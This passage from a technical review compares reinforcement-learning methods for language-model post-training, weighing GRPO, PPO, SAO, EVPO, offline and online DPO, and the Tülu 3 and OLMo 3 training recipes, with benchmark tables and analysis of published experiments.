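The researchers trained Qwen2.5 3B on 10,000 mathematics problems and Qwen3.5 4B on terminal tasks, in which the model ran shell commands for up to 64 turns and hidden tests determined the reward at the end. They pretrained the value models and gave them the solutions or the grading tests as input. They ran PPO with up to three settings of VAPO's length-based λ. At the first token of a long answer, these settings gave the final reward a weight of almost zero, 14% or 51%. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks and two terminal benchmarks.

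| Task | Answers per update | GRPO | PPO, almost zero | PPO, 14% | PPO, 51% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics | 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics | 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics | 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| Mathematics | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
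| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best PPO variant led GRPO by 2.7 points at a batch size of 4 and by 1.9 points at 16. At 1,024, GRPO was clearly ahead of the most heavily bootstrapped variant and level with the other two, which is the pattern the formula predicts. In terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and all three methods tied at 2,048.

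The results on terminal tasks matter more in practice than those in mathematics, because PPO's lead on terminal tasks was still large at 512 answers, whereas its best lead in mathematics had fallen to 0.8 points at 256. Few developers would train on four answers at a time, which left GRPO with only two answers in each group. VAPO, for example, used batches of 512.

The control tasks also suggest that episode length matters. In Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole, GRPO outperformed the most heavily bootstrapped PPO variant with 4 or more episodes per update when each episode had 5 actions. It needed 256 episodes per update when episodes had 25 actions, and 65,536 when they had 200. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, the two lightly bootstrapped PPO variants still outperformed GRPO at 65,536 episodes per update, the largest size tested.

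All runs in a setting made the same number of updates, so larger batches used more computation. In terminal tasks, PPO with 128 answers per update scored about as well as GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours compared with GRPO's 342. The PPO figure excludes about 50 GPU-hours for pretraining the value model, which all the PPO runs shared. A developer training a single policy would need to do that pretraining too, but the total of about 141 GPU-hours would still be less than half of GRPO's. At 2,048 answers per update, GRPO matched both PPO variants with 18–29% less computation.

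The study used only one starting model in each language-model setting and one training seed for terminal tasks. The margins of error for terminal tasks come from repeated evaluations of the same policy, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. Still, PPO led in all four comparisons at the smaller batch sizes, which makes luck a less likely explanation. Wei and colleagues also kept the policy's learning rate the same at every batch size. A lower rate might have helped GRPO with small, noisy batches, though it might have helped PPO too.

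Showing the value model the solutions probably doesn't explain PPO's results in mathematics, since removing them changed the benchmark average by at most 0.3 points. The researchers report no such check for terminal tasks, where the value model saw the tests that determined the reward.

### The case for single rollouts

Using groups also causes delays in long tasks, because some attempts take much longer than others. Suppose seven of eight attempts at a coding task take ten minutes and the last takes an hour. GRPO can't compute any advantages until the last one finishes, and an asynchronous system may have updated the policy many times by then. Some settings allow only one attempt. In a live product, for example, a user reacts to the one answer they receive.

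Hou and colleagues therefore designed Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization (SAO), which samples one rollout per task and trains on it as soon as it arrives. SAO relies on a value model, which they pretrain on a lot of data and update twice for every policy update. GAE skips the text that tools return, since the policy didn't write it. SAO also masks tokens whose probability has changed too much, instead of clipping them.

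They trained Qwen3-30B-A3B with 128 rollouts per update. The first four benchmarks are mathematics with a Python tool, and the last is software engineering.

| Benchmark | GRPO with masking | SAO with masking only | Full SAO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 93.5 | 94.2 | 97.3 |
| BeyondAIME | 70.8 | 71.5 | 74.8 |
| HMMT November 2025 | 84.0 | 86.7 | 88.3 |
| IMOAnswerBench | 70.0 | 71.3 | 74.0 |
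| SWE-bench Verified | 27.0 | | 29.8 |

GRPO without this masking collapsed after about 160 steps, so the masked version is the fairer comparison. The middle column appears to show single rollouts without the improvements to value training. If so, those improvements account for more than half of SAO's lead on three of the four mathematics benchmarks.

Single rollouts did much worse without a value model. When Hou and colleagues used the average of the last eight rewards for each problem as the baseline, the AIME 2025 score was 79.8. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (Xu and Ding, 2025) proposes a more refined baseline of this kind, a running estimate that adapts as the policy changes. Hou and colleagues say that this baseline also does worse than SAO, but they give scores only for the simple average.

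They also tried predicting one value per turn instead of one per token, which shortens the chain of predictions. After 400 steps, the better of two per-turn designs scored 87.3 on AIME 2025, compared with 89.8 for per-token values. The developers of GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters, used SAO in its training. This shows that SAO can run at that scale, but not that GRPO would have done worse.

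### When the value model starts out poor

Other researchers can't easily repeat SAO's results, because its pretrained value model isn't public. In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method without that pretraining, training the value model for only ten steps before the policy started to learn. They trained Qwen3-4B for 500 steps and tested it on three years of AIME problems.

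In mathematics without tools, GRPO led the single-rollout method by 11.1 points after 200 steps and by 1.7 at the end. With a Python tool, GRPO led by 6.0 points after 100 steps but finished 1.4 points behind. On 90 problems, 1.4 points is little more than one extra correct answer, so this final lead is weak evidence for the single-rollout method.

Bai and colleagues blame the slow start on the value model, whose predictions were at first far worse than a constant. This can't be the whole explanation in mathematics, where the policy fell behind mainly after step 50, when explained variance was already positive. By then the value model's predictions may only have reflected how hard each problem was, which GRPO's group average already accounts for.

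Their solution starts with groups of eight answers and trains the policy as GRPO does. Meanwhile, the value model learns to predict how far each answer's reward will be from its group's average, so recognizing easy problems doesn't help it. Once the value model separates correct answers from incorrect ones well enough, training switches permanently to single rollouts. The final scores were 67.0 in mathematics, compared with 63.6 for GRPO, and 64.6 with the tool, compared with 61.8.

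GRPO's lead in mathematics also seems to depend on how good the value model is. Qi and colleagues compared BPCO, their value-model recipe, using one answer per problem, with Dr. GRPO using 16. With the same total number of answers, BPCO matched or beat Dr. GRPO on models with 1.5 to 30 billion parameters. But the value model also needs memory and computation, which this comparison leaves out.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, let the program choose again at every step. For each prompt, it uses the value model if explained variance within the group is positive, and the group average otherwise. They justify the threshold by writing explained variance as

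$$\mathrm{EV}=\frac{S-E}{S+N}$$

where S is how much the true values vary, E is the variance of the value model's errors, and N is the variance that comes from chance in the rest of the answer. The sign depends only on whether S is larger than E. Suppose S is 0.02 and N is 0.18. If E is 0.04, explained variance is −0.10 and the value model adds noise. If E falls to 0.01, explained variance is only 0.05, but the value model is already the better baseline.

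They tested the method on two grid puzzles, an online shopping task and mathematics, with Qwen2.5 models of 3 or 7 billion parameters.

| Task | GRPO | PPO | EVPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 15.6% | 31.4% | 60.4% |
| FrozenLake | 23.4% | 61.1% | 68.4% |
| WebShop | 14.3% | 25.2% | 30.3% |
| Mathematics | 37.9% | 37.3% | 41.6% |

PPO scored well above GRPO on the three multi-turn tasks and about the same in mathematics, much as in the comparison by Wei and colleagues. Each score is the method's best result during training, measured on only 32 validation problems per task, so small differences mean little. EVPO also needs the extra computation of both PPO and GRPO, because it trains a value model and samples a group of answers for every prompt.

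## Does PPO beat DPO, and why?

PPO usually beats DPO when both learn from the same preference pairs. In tests on models from 2023 and 2024, PPO's lead was small on general benchmarks and much larger in competitive programming. Much of this lead seems to come from training on new answers from the policy, because DPO also improves a lot when it trains on such answers.

The earliest comparison favoured DPO. In a summarization test by Rafailov and colleagues, with GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's win rate was about 61% and PPO's was 57%, according to *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers. Later teams compared the two methods on more tasks and paid more attention to PPO's settings.

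### The same pairs, two algorithms

Ivison and colleagues trained Tülu 2 13B with both algorithms, using the same preference pairs from five datasets. They trained PPO's reward model on those pairs and took its prompts from the same dataset, so PPO had no extra labels. The table shows each method's overall average, then PPO's lead over DPO overall and by category.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | Lead | Reasoning | Coding | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following |
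|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +0.6 | 0.0 | +4.0 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +1.2 | −1.0 | +0.5 | −2.7 | +12.1 | −1.1 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +0.1 | +1.0 | +1.7 | −2.0 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +0.3 | +5.4 | +6.6 | −8.0 | −0.7 | −1.0 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.2 | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | −0.1 | +1.6 |
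| Average | | | +0.7 | +1.3 | +2.9 | −2.5 | +2.3 | +0.1 |

PPO had the higher average on every dataset. The difference is small but statistically significant at the 5% level, though the gaps on HH-RLHF and Nectar could easily be noise.

In some categories, PPO's average lead comes mostly from one dataset. Its lead in safety comes from Chatbot Arena, where DPO lowered the score from 91.8 to 67.3 and PPO lowered it to 79.4. On the other four datasets, PPO's safety score was on average 0.2 points below DPO's. Most of the lead in reasoning comes from Nectar. Coding is the only category in which PPO led on all five datasets. The coding benchmarks count a problem as solved if any of ten programs passes the tests, so PPO's lead may come from more varied programs as well as better ones.

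The PPO models were far more likely than the DPO models to write out their reasoning on mathematics problems, even when the prompt contained no example of it. Ivison and colleagues suggest that this explains the gain in reasoning. PPO also led by 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2. Since its overall lead in instruction following was only 0.1 points, it must have trailed DPO by about three points or more on IFEval.

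On Llama 3 8B, the SFT model averaged 61.3 and DPO averaged 64.1. PPO averaged 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. The paper states in one sentence that DPO beat PPO in these runs, but this is probably a mistake, because it contradicts both the scores and the paper's own recommendation of PPO. PPO's advantage also moved to instruction following, where it led by 5.6 points with the smaller reward model, compared with only 0.3 in coding. PPO was also less dependable, since the run with added mathematics and coding prompts fell to 58.9, below the SFT model.

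In these experiments, PPO's lead over DPO was as large on UltraFeedback, the best of the five datasets, as on any other. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites the experiments as evidence that DPO can match PPO when the preference data are good, but the scores don't support that.

### What the lead costs

To achieve these gains, PPO and its reward model took about 82 hours to train, roughly nine times as long as DPO, which took about nine hours. Ivison and colleagues give the number of processors only for PPO, which ran on the larger of their two pod sizes. If DPO ran on the smaller one, PPO used about 18 times as much processor time. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* gives a lower usual ratio of four to eight.

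With the reward model included, even the faster PPO run, which used larger batches, took more than twice as long as DPO. It scored 61.1 on average, compared with 61.0 for DPO.

The cost was already high before DPO existed. *Large Language Models* gives figures for the largest InstructGPT models, which took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for PPO. (A petaflop/s-day is a day of computing at 10¹⁵ operations per second.)

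### A larger gap in competitive programming

Xu and colleagues found a much bigger difference on harder tasks. They trained Code Llama, Meta's 2023 family of programming models, on two collections of competition problems. For PPO, the reward depended on whether a program passed the problem's tests. On APPS, one of the two collections, a program earned 10 points if it passed every test and nothing otherwise.

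They also tried DPO-Iter, a version of DPO with newer pairs. On APPS, the base model wrote five programs for each problem, and the tests sorted them into chosen and rejected answers. If none worked, a correct solution from the dataset became the chosen answer. These are the results for the 34-billion-parameter model.

| Method | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
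|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% | 15.2% |
| DPO | | | | 0.0% |
| DPO-Iter | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% | 3.2% |
| PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% | 22.4% |

On APPS, a model solves a problem if at least one of its five programs works. On CodeContests, it writes 1,000 programs, checks them against the tests in the problem description and submits ten. The model trained with PPO solved 22.4% of the CodeContests problems, compared with 16.4% for AlphaCode, an earlier system with 41 billion parameters.

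PPO clearly did better here, but the comparison exaggerates DPO's weakness. On CodeContests, DPO trained on correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, and the model then wrote meaningless fragments of code. It scored zero, while the SFT model scored 15.2%, which suggests that training broke down. On APPS, many of the chosen programs came from the dataset because the base model had solved nothing, so they may have been unlike anything it would write. But PPO didn't improve the 7-billion-parameter model, which solved 30.0% of the introductory problems before PPO and 29.4% after.

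PPO's success also depended on its settings. Xu and colleagues started with a basic version that used batches of 64 answers, then added three changes one after another. The first column shows the score that a separate reward model gave to answers in dialogue, and the last shows the share of CodeContests problems that at least one of 1,000 programs solved.

| Version | HH-RLHF dialogue | APPS, introductory | APPS, competition | CodeContests |
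|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| With advantage whitening | 0.716 | 38.1% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches too | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| With a moving reference model too | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

Basic PPO was far worse than DPO-Iter on APPS, so a team that had stopped there would have concluded that DPO was the better algorithm. The last version of PPO uses a slowly updated average of the policy's past weights as the reference model, which lets the policy move further from where it started. None of the changes to PPO made much difference in dialogue, which may be why Ivison and colleagues did well with batches of 64 and a frozen reference model.

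PPO's lead was smaller in dialogue. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on HH-RLHF with each method and used GPT-4 as the judge. PPO's answers won 42% of the comparisons, DPO's won 30%, and the rest were ties. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, a review from October 2026, still uses this comparison to illustrate the difference between the methods.

On SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety, DPO needed much more preparation than PPO to produce safe answers. Starting from a general SFT model, PPO produced safe answers 99.5% of the time and DPO 55.4%. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe answers first raised DPO's figure to 71.8%. Dropping pairs in which both answers were unsafe raised it to 80.8%, and also dropping pairs in which both were safe raised it to 95.8%. But the last step removed many of the comparisons DPO used to learn helpfulness,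 and its helpfulness score fell from 2.46 to −2.86. PPO's helpfulness score was 1.69 without any of this preparation.

### Why the theory doesn't settle it

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to distrust DPO. They prove that if PPO perfectly optimizes a reward model that fits the preference pairs, the resulting policy also minimizes the DPO loss. They argue that DPO has other solutions too, including bad ones that PPO could never reach. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* repeats this result.

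The second step relies on their three-answer example, which works only because one answer has a reference probability of exactly zero. Suppose instead that the reference model gives the three answers probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.10, and that β is 1. The only preference pair ranks the first answer above the second. DPO might end up with this policy:

| | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Answer in no pair |
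|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| DPO's policy | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.89 |
| Implicit reward | −1.50 | −3.81 | 2.19 |

A separate reward model that gave the answers the same three scores would fit the pair equally well. If PPO optimized those scores perfectly, it would arrive at the same policy. So if every answer has nonzero probability and the reward model can assign any scores, DPO and PPO have the same possible solutions.

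In practice, PPO and DPO differ in which solution training finds. A learned reward model would have to give the unseen answer a score of 2.19 to mislead PPO this badly. That can happen, but Razin and colleagues found that separate reward models generalized better than DPO's implicit rewards when familiar content appeared in new wording. PPO also uses the reward model to score new answers from the policy during training, which DPO does not do.

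### Fresh answers or wider coverage?

PPO's reward model is trained on the same preference pairs as DPO, so it adds no information about what people prefer. It's therefore a little surprising that training on new answers scored by this model helps. Tang, Guo and colleagues investigated why in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024).

They used the IPO loss, a close relative of DPO's, both offline and online. In the offline version, the policy trained on a fixed set of pairs. In the online version, the policy generated two new answers to each prompt, and a preference model trained on the fixed pairs picked the better one. The policies were T5 models with 770 million parameters, and an 11-billion-parameter model took the place of human judges, much as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues.

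Online training reached a higher peak on all four datasets, and it usually gave better results at the same distance from the SFT model. Tang and colleagues tried many settings for the offline runs but only one for the online runs, so better tuning can't explain the online lead.

To test whether the online runs did better because they covered a wider range of answers, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a new policy on them in random order. On three of the four datasets, this policy did little better than ordinary offline training, even though it saw exactly the same answers as the online one. With the pairs in their original order, it would have repeated the online run step for step. The online policy's advantage therefore came from training on answers it was likely to give at that point. Light shuffling did no harm, so the answers could be somewhat old.

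Coverage still seems to matter in some cases. On the fourth dataset, from Chatbot Arena, the shuffled pairs worked nearly as well as online training. The same happened more generally when Tang and colleagues replaced IPO with a loss that only imitates the better answer. As the policies grew to 11 billion parameters, the shuffled pairs caught up with online training on two of the three datasets tested, while the original offline pairs caught up more slowly. Current models are much larger, so coverage could explain more of the gap today than it did in these small models.

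Better answers didn't solve the problem either. When the fully trained online policy wrote both answers in every pair, a new model trained on those pairs barely improved on the SFT model. Pairs worked better when at least one answer came from the SFT model. Geng and colleagues saw a similar result when two strong models wrote the pairs for a weaker student.

Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) show when fresh answers help in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*. They varied PPO's batch size but always used 64 answers per update. With larger batches, the policy went through more updates before generating new answers, so it trained on older ones.

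They first rewarded the shortest answers, which the starting model rarely wrote. Training on fresh answers was faster and made the final answers shorter. When they instead rewarded answers close to the average length, which the starting model wrote all the time, the age of the answers hardly mattered. The advantage of fresh answers grew when they made the preference pairs much less like the starting model's own answers. Two other algorithms with fresh sampling gave similar results, including on more realistic preference data with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

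This fits the pattern in the larger comparisons. After SFT, Code Llama could already hold a conversation but seldom solved competition problems. PPO's lead over DPO was greatest on those problems, where training had to make rare successes common.

### Is judging easier than writing?

People can often recognize a good answer that they couldn't write. Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, apply this idea to language models as another explanation. If judging answers is easier to learn than writing them, a reward model can learn what a good answer looks like from relatively few preference pairs. PPO then uses the reward model's scores to search for a policy that writes such answers, whereas DPO has to learn that policy directly from the same pairs.

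Tang and colleagues' measurements partly support this. Their preference models ranked between 70% and 90% of the training pairs correctly, while the policies from offline training peaked at about 70%. But a policy's ranking accuracy was a poor guide to the quality of its own answers. Online policies ranked the stored pairs no better than chance and still wrote better answers than offline ones. An accurate preference model evidently helps only when it scores answers from the current policy.

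This explanation applies only when the policy already succeeds occasionally. Razin and colleagues trained a model to recognize Hamiltonian cycles, but it couldn't write a single one, so PPO starting from that model would have had no correct answers to reinforce.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi et al., 2025) covers the case where the models can't represent the ideal reward or the ideal policy. DPO and PPO then make different compromises, and an invented example shows how these can favour PPO.

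Suppose a prompt has a clear answer, a vague one and a gibberish one, and the policy has a single parameter. Raising it by t adds t to the logit of the clear answer and 2t to that of the gibberish, so the policy can't raise one without raising the other. The reference model writes gibberish once in a thousand and the other two about equally often. Half of the stored pairs prefer the clear answer to the vague one, and the other half prefer the vague answer to the gibberish.

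With β at 1, the DPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(t)=-\tfrac12\log\sigma(t)-\tfrac12\log\sigma(-2t)$$

DPO lowers t to about −0.42, where its loss is lowest, because the pairs with gibberish count as much as the others and changing t moves gibberish twice as far. This makes the clear answer about a third less likely relative to the vague one. If the true rewards are 1, 0 and −1, PPO raises t to about 0.93, which makes the clear answer 2.5 times as likely relative to the vague one. PPO can raise t this far because the policy still writes gibberish less than 1% of the time.

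PPO loses this advantage when the reward model is the weaker part, because it then optimizes the wrong goal, while DPO uses no separate reward model. This kind of compromise should affect larger policies less. In Tang and colleagues' runs, the gap did shrink as policies grew, but only slowly, and it may have shrunk for other reasons.

### Giving DPO fresh answers

PPO differs from DPO in its loss, its value model and its use of fresh answers from the current policy. Researchers can isolate the effect of fresh answers by keeping the DPO loss and training on new pairs as the policy changes. In this method, called online DPO, the policy generates several answers before every update, and a reward model or a program picks the chosen and rejected ones. If online DPO performs as well as PPO, PPO's advantage came mainly from the fresh answers.

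Xu and colleagues trained DPO in rounds, with new preference pairs in each round, and called this DPO-Iter. On HH-RLHF, DPO scored 0.611 on a separate reward model, DPO-Iter 0.678 and PPO 0.718, so the newer pairs closed more than half of the gap between DPO and PPO. On SafeRLHF, four rounds made DPO as safe as PPO, but its answers remained less helpful.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, ran a finer test at Meta with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They varied how often the current policy replaced the older copy that generated the training answers. In offline DPO, the starting model generated all the answers. In semi-online DPO, the current policy replaced the older copy every 5, 10 or 100 updates. They also ran GRPO, which always used answers from the current policy.

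For mathematics, a program marked the solutions and paired a correct one with an incorrect one. For general requests, an 8-billion-parameter reward model scored the answers, and the highest- and lowest-scoring ones formed a pair. GPT-4 models judged the answers on the last two benchmarks.

| Method | Updates between copies | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
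| Offline DPO | Never copied | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | 100 | 58.9 | | |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO | 5 | | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 1 | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO improved Llama's mathematics only about half as much as online DPO did. This is strong evidence that fresh answers help, because the offline pairs also came from Llama's own answers and the same program marked them. The differences among the other four mathematics runs are within the margin of error. On general requests, online DPO did better than GRPO on one benchmark and worse on the other.

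The form of the loss seems to have mattered little. Lanchantin and colleagues tried pairing every correct solution with every incorrect one, and then combined that loss with GRPO's, but neither change made a substantial difference. Adding a term that rewards the chosen answer's likelihood didn't help either, because the chosen answers lost little probability in these runs.

The results also cast doubt on Xu and colleagues' view that DPO fails on hard tasks even with nearly perfect feedback, since DPO worked well in Lanchantin and colleagues' mathematics runs, where a program judged the answers. Competition code may still be harder for DPO, but the APPS experiment can't show that, because its programs came from the base model or the dataset.

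Online DPO can still over-optimize. The model's Math500 score fell from 47.4 to 35.0 after training only on general requests. Its answers to general requests also tended to grow longer, probably because the reward model favoured length. Lanchantin and colleagues therefore chose checkpoints using scores adjusted for length.

Training on fresh answers from the current model explains much of the gap between DPO and PPO in ordinary mathematics and conversation. But these experiments compared DPO with GRPO rather than PPO, and no task here had the dozens of steps that make a value model most useful, so PPO could still have an advantage over online DPO in long tasks.

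Online DPO also loses DPO's greatest saving in computation, because the policy has to generate answers during training. Semi-online DPO recovers some of that saving. If the copy of the policy that generates answers changes only every 100 updates, machines can generate the answers for all 100 in parallel. Lanchantin and colleagues found that this interval worked well for mathematics but was too unstable for general requests, where they used intervals of five and ten.

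### When DPO is still the better choice

PPO's 0.7-point lead may not justify using it on a fixed budget. Ivison and colleagues could have run DPO nine times in the time they needed for one PPO run and its reward model. A developer could use those runs to test different preference data, which matter more than the algorithm. Across the five datasets in the matched comparison, the choice of data changed DPO's average by up to 6.3 points, while switching between DPO and PPO changed the average by at most 1.2 points on any dataset. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* argues on similar grounds that researchers may be putting their effort into the wrong part of the process.

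DPO also has fewer parts that can fail. Basic PPO more than halved Code Llama's score on introductory problems until Xu and colleagues changed PPO's settings, and a developer may need several expensive runs to find such a fault. But Lanchantin and colleagues often saw DPO diverge suddenly. They reduced the problem by raising epsilon, a small constant in the Adam optimizer that keeps updates from becoming too large when gradients are close to zero.

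Stored preference pairs are most likely to be enough when the starting model already gives good answers fairly often, as in Tajwar and colleagues' test with average-length answers. The gap between PPO and DPO is small on average but can be much larger on harder tasks. On the competition problems in APPS, PPO more than doubled the SFT model's score, while DPO-Iter slightly lowered it.

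## How do training recipes divide the work by task and domain?

Developers who publish complete recipes usually run both preference training and online reinforcement learning, one after the other, and use them for different tasks. The division depends mostly on whether a program can check the answer. If it can, the developer can score any number of new answers with little compute, which suits online training. Otherwise, the developer needs stored preference pairs or a model to judge the answers.

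Many tasks fall somewhere in between. *Olmo 3* describes five ways of scoring answers in the last stage of training.

| Task | Source of the score | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A program compares the final answer with the solution | 0 or 1 |
| Code | A program runs tests | 0 or 1, or the share of tests passed |
| Precise instructions | Functions check each constraint | 1 if the answer meets them all, otherwise 0 |
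| Conversation with a reference answer | Qwen3 32B compares the answer with the reference | 0 to 1 |
| Open conversation | Qwen3 32B judges the answer by itself | 0 to 1 |

### What each stage adds in Tülu 3 and OLMo 3

In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) describe a recipe for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. They started with SFT on about 939,000 prompts, then used length-normalized DPO for the preference stage, choosing it over PPO because it was simpler and took fewer resources to experiment with. In the last stage, they used PPO with a program that gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The roughly 30,000 prompts for this stage included problems from the GSM8K and MATH training sets and instructions that a program can check, such as writing a required number of paragraphs.

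PPO still needed a reward model here, but only to initialize the value model. On GSM8K, initializing it from the reward model worked better than initializing it from the DPO model. However, Yuan and colleagues found that the same initialization failed on reasoning that ran to thousands of tokens. When Lambert and colleagues added the reward model's scores to the program's scores, the results became noisier.

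The Allen Institute for AI soon dropped PPO from this stage. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 used GRPO instead and so no longer needed a reward model. OLMo 3 keeps the order of SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning, and uses a version of GRPO without the KL penalty or the division by the group's standard deviation. This version also discards groups in which every answer gets the same reward, and samples more answers to fill the batch.

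The table gives each model's scores after SFT, after DPO and after reinforcement learning. OLMo 3 Instruct, unlike the Think version, answers directly.

| Benchmark | Tülu 3 8B | OLMo 3 Instruct 7B | OLMo 3 Think 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 65.1 → 79.6 → 87.3 | 94.4 → 92.4 → 95.1 |
| AIME 2025, harder mathematics | | 7.2 → 20.4 → 32.5 | 57.6 → 62.7 → 64.6 |
| HumanEval+, short programs | 81.4 → 78.6 → 79.2 | 69.8 → 72.9 → 77.2 | 88.2 → 91.4 → 89.9 |
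| LiveCodeBench, harder programs | | 20.0 → 18.8 → 29.5 | 67.8 → 75.1 → 75.2 |
| IFEval, precise instructions | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 81.7 → 82.0 → 85.6 | 77.9 → 75.9 → 88.2 |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 67.1 → 69.1 → 69.1 | 74.9 → 74.8 → 77.8 |
| PopQA, obscure facts | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 16.5 → 20.7 → 14.1 | 20.8 → 24.7 → 23.7 |
| AlpacaEval 2, conversation | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 21.8 → 43.3 → 40.9 | 43.9 → 50.6 → 52.1 |
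| Safety | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 89.5 → 89.9 → 87.6 | 65.8 → 67.7 → 70.7 |

The two projects used different test settings, so only the changes within each model are comparable.

As expected, most of the gain in conversation came from DPO. In Tülu 3 8B, DPO also raised the MATH score by 10.5 points, while PPO added only 1.7, even though PPO trained on that benchmark's training questions. The preference pairs also included mathematics problems, so DPO could improve some of the same skills. But in the largest Tülu 3 model, DPO lowered the MATH score from 63.4 to 59.9, and PPO then raised it to 67.3.

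Coding results suggest that a verifiable reward helps most with the skills it covers. Tülu 3 trained on no coding problems in its last stage, and its HumanEval+ score rose by only 0.6 points. OLMo 3 Instruct trained on coding problems in its last stage, and its LiveCodeBench score rose by 10.7 points. OLMo 3 Think also trained on them, but DPO had already produced nearly all of its gain on LiveCodeBench.

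Reinforcement learning did the most to help OLMo 3 Think follow precise instructions, adding 12.3 points on IFEval. Part of this gain may come from practice, because the training prompts contain the same kinds of constraints as the test. But the model's score also rose from 28.3 to 41.6 on IFBench, which tests constraints the model didn't see in training.

Scores on knowledge benchmarks changed less, and the last training stage sometimes lowered them. OLMo 3 Instruct lost 6.6 points on PopQA during reinforcement learning, perhaps because few of the rewards depended on remembering obscure facts.

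Tülu 3 8B's safety score fell in both stages after SFT, although the preference data included safety prompts. The 70-billion-parameter version's score fell from 94.4 after SFT to 88.3 at the end of training. One possible cause is likelihood displacement, which lowered refusal rates in Razin and colleagues' experiments.

OLMo 3 also tested longer reinforcement learning by extending the 32-billion-parameter Think run from 750 steps to 2,300. The resulting model was released as OLMo 3.1.

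| Benchmark | After SFT | After DPO | After 750 steps | After 2,300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 66.2 | 70.7 | 72.5 | 78.1 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |
| PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The longer run greatly improved instruction following. Safety improved too, even though the training prompts covered only mathematics, code, precise instructions and general conversation. But the AlpacaEval 2 score fell, losing all its gains from DPO. According to *Olmo 3*, leaving out the KL penalty doesn't lead to over-optimization. The drop on AlpacaEval 2 casts some doubt on this, though only a matching run with the penalty could show whether it would have helped.

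### Why preference training comes first

A developer might consider skipping DPO if reinforcement learning improves mathematics and code. To test this option, the OLMo 3 team ran 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 7-billion-parameter Think model, once from the SFT version and once from the DPO version. The results are averaged over ten benchmarks.

| Training | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | IFEval |
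|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 57.6 | 67.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT and DPO | 72.7 | 62.7 | 75.1 | 75.9 |
| SFT and reinforcement learning | 71.9 | 62.4 | 70.7 | 82.8 |
| All three | 74.1 | 64.2 | 73.4 | 82.3 |

DPO added 2.6 points without reinforcement learning and 2.2 points with it, so the model mostly learned different things from the two stages. These scores come from a single evaluation run, and the gaps on individual benchmarks are sometimes small. Lambert and colleagues saw something similar in Tülu 3. PPO eventually reached the same reward on the training questions from the SFT model as from the DPO model, but the policy had to move further from its starting point when it began from the SFT model. Stronger starting models usually led to higher test scores.

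DPO may help by giving GRPO more correct answers to reinforce. With up to 32 attempts at each AIME problem, OLMo 3's DPO model solved more problems at least once than its SFT model did.

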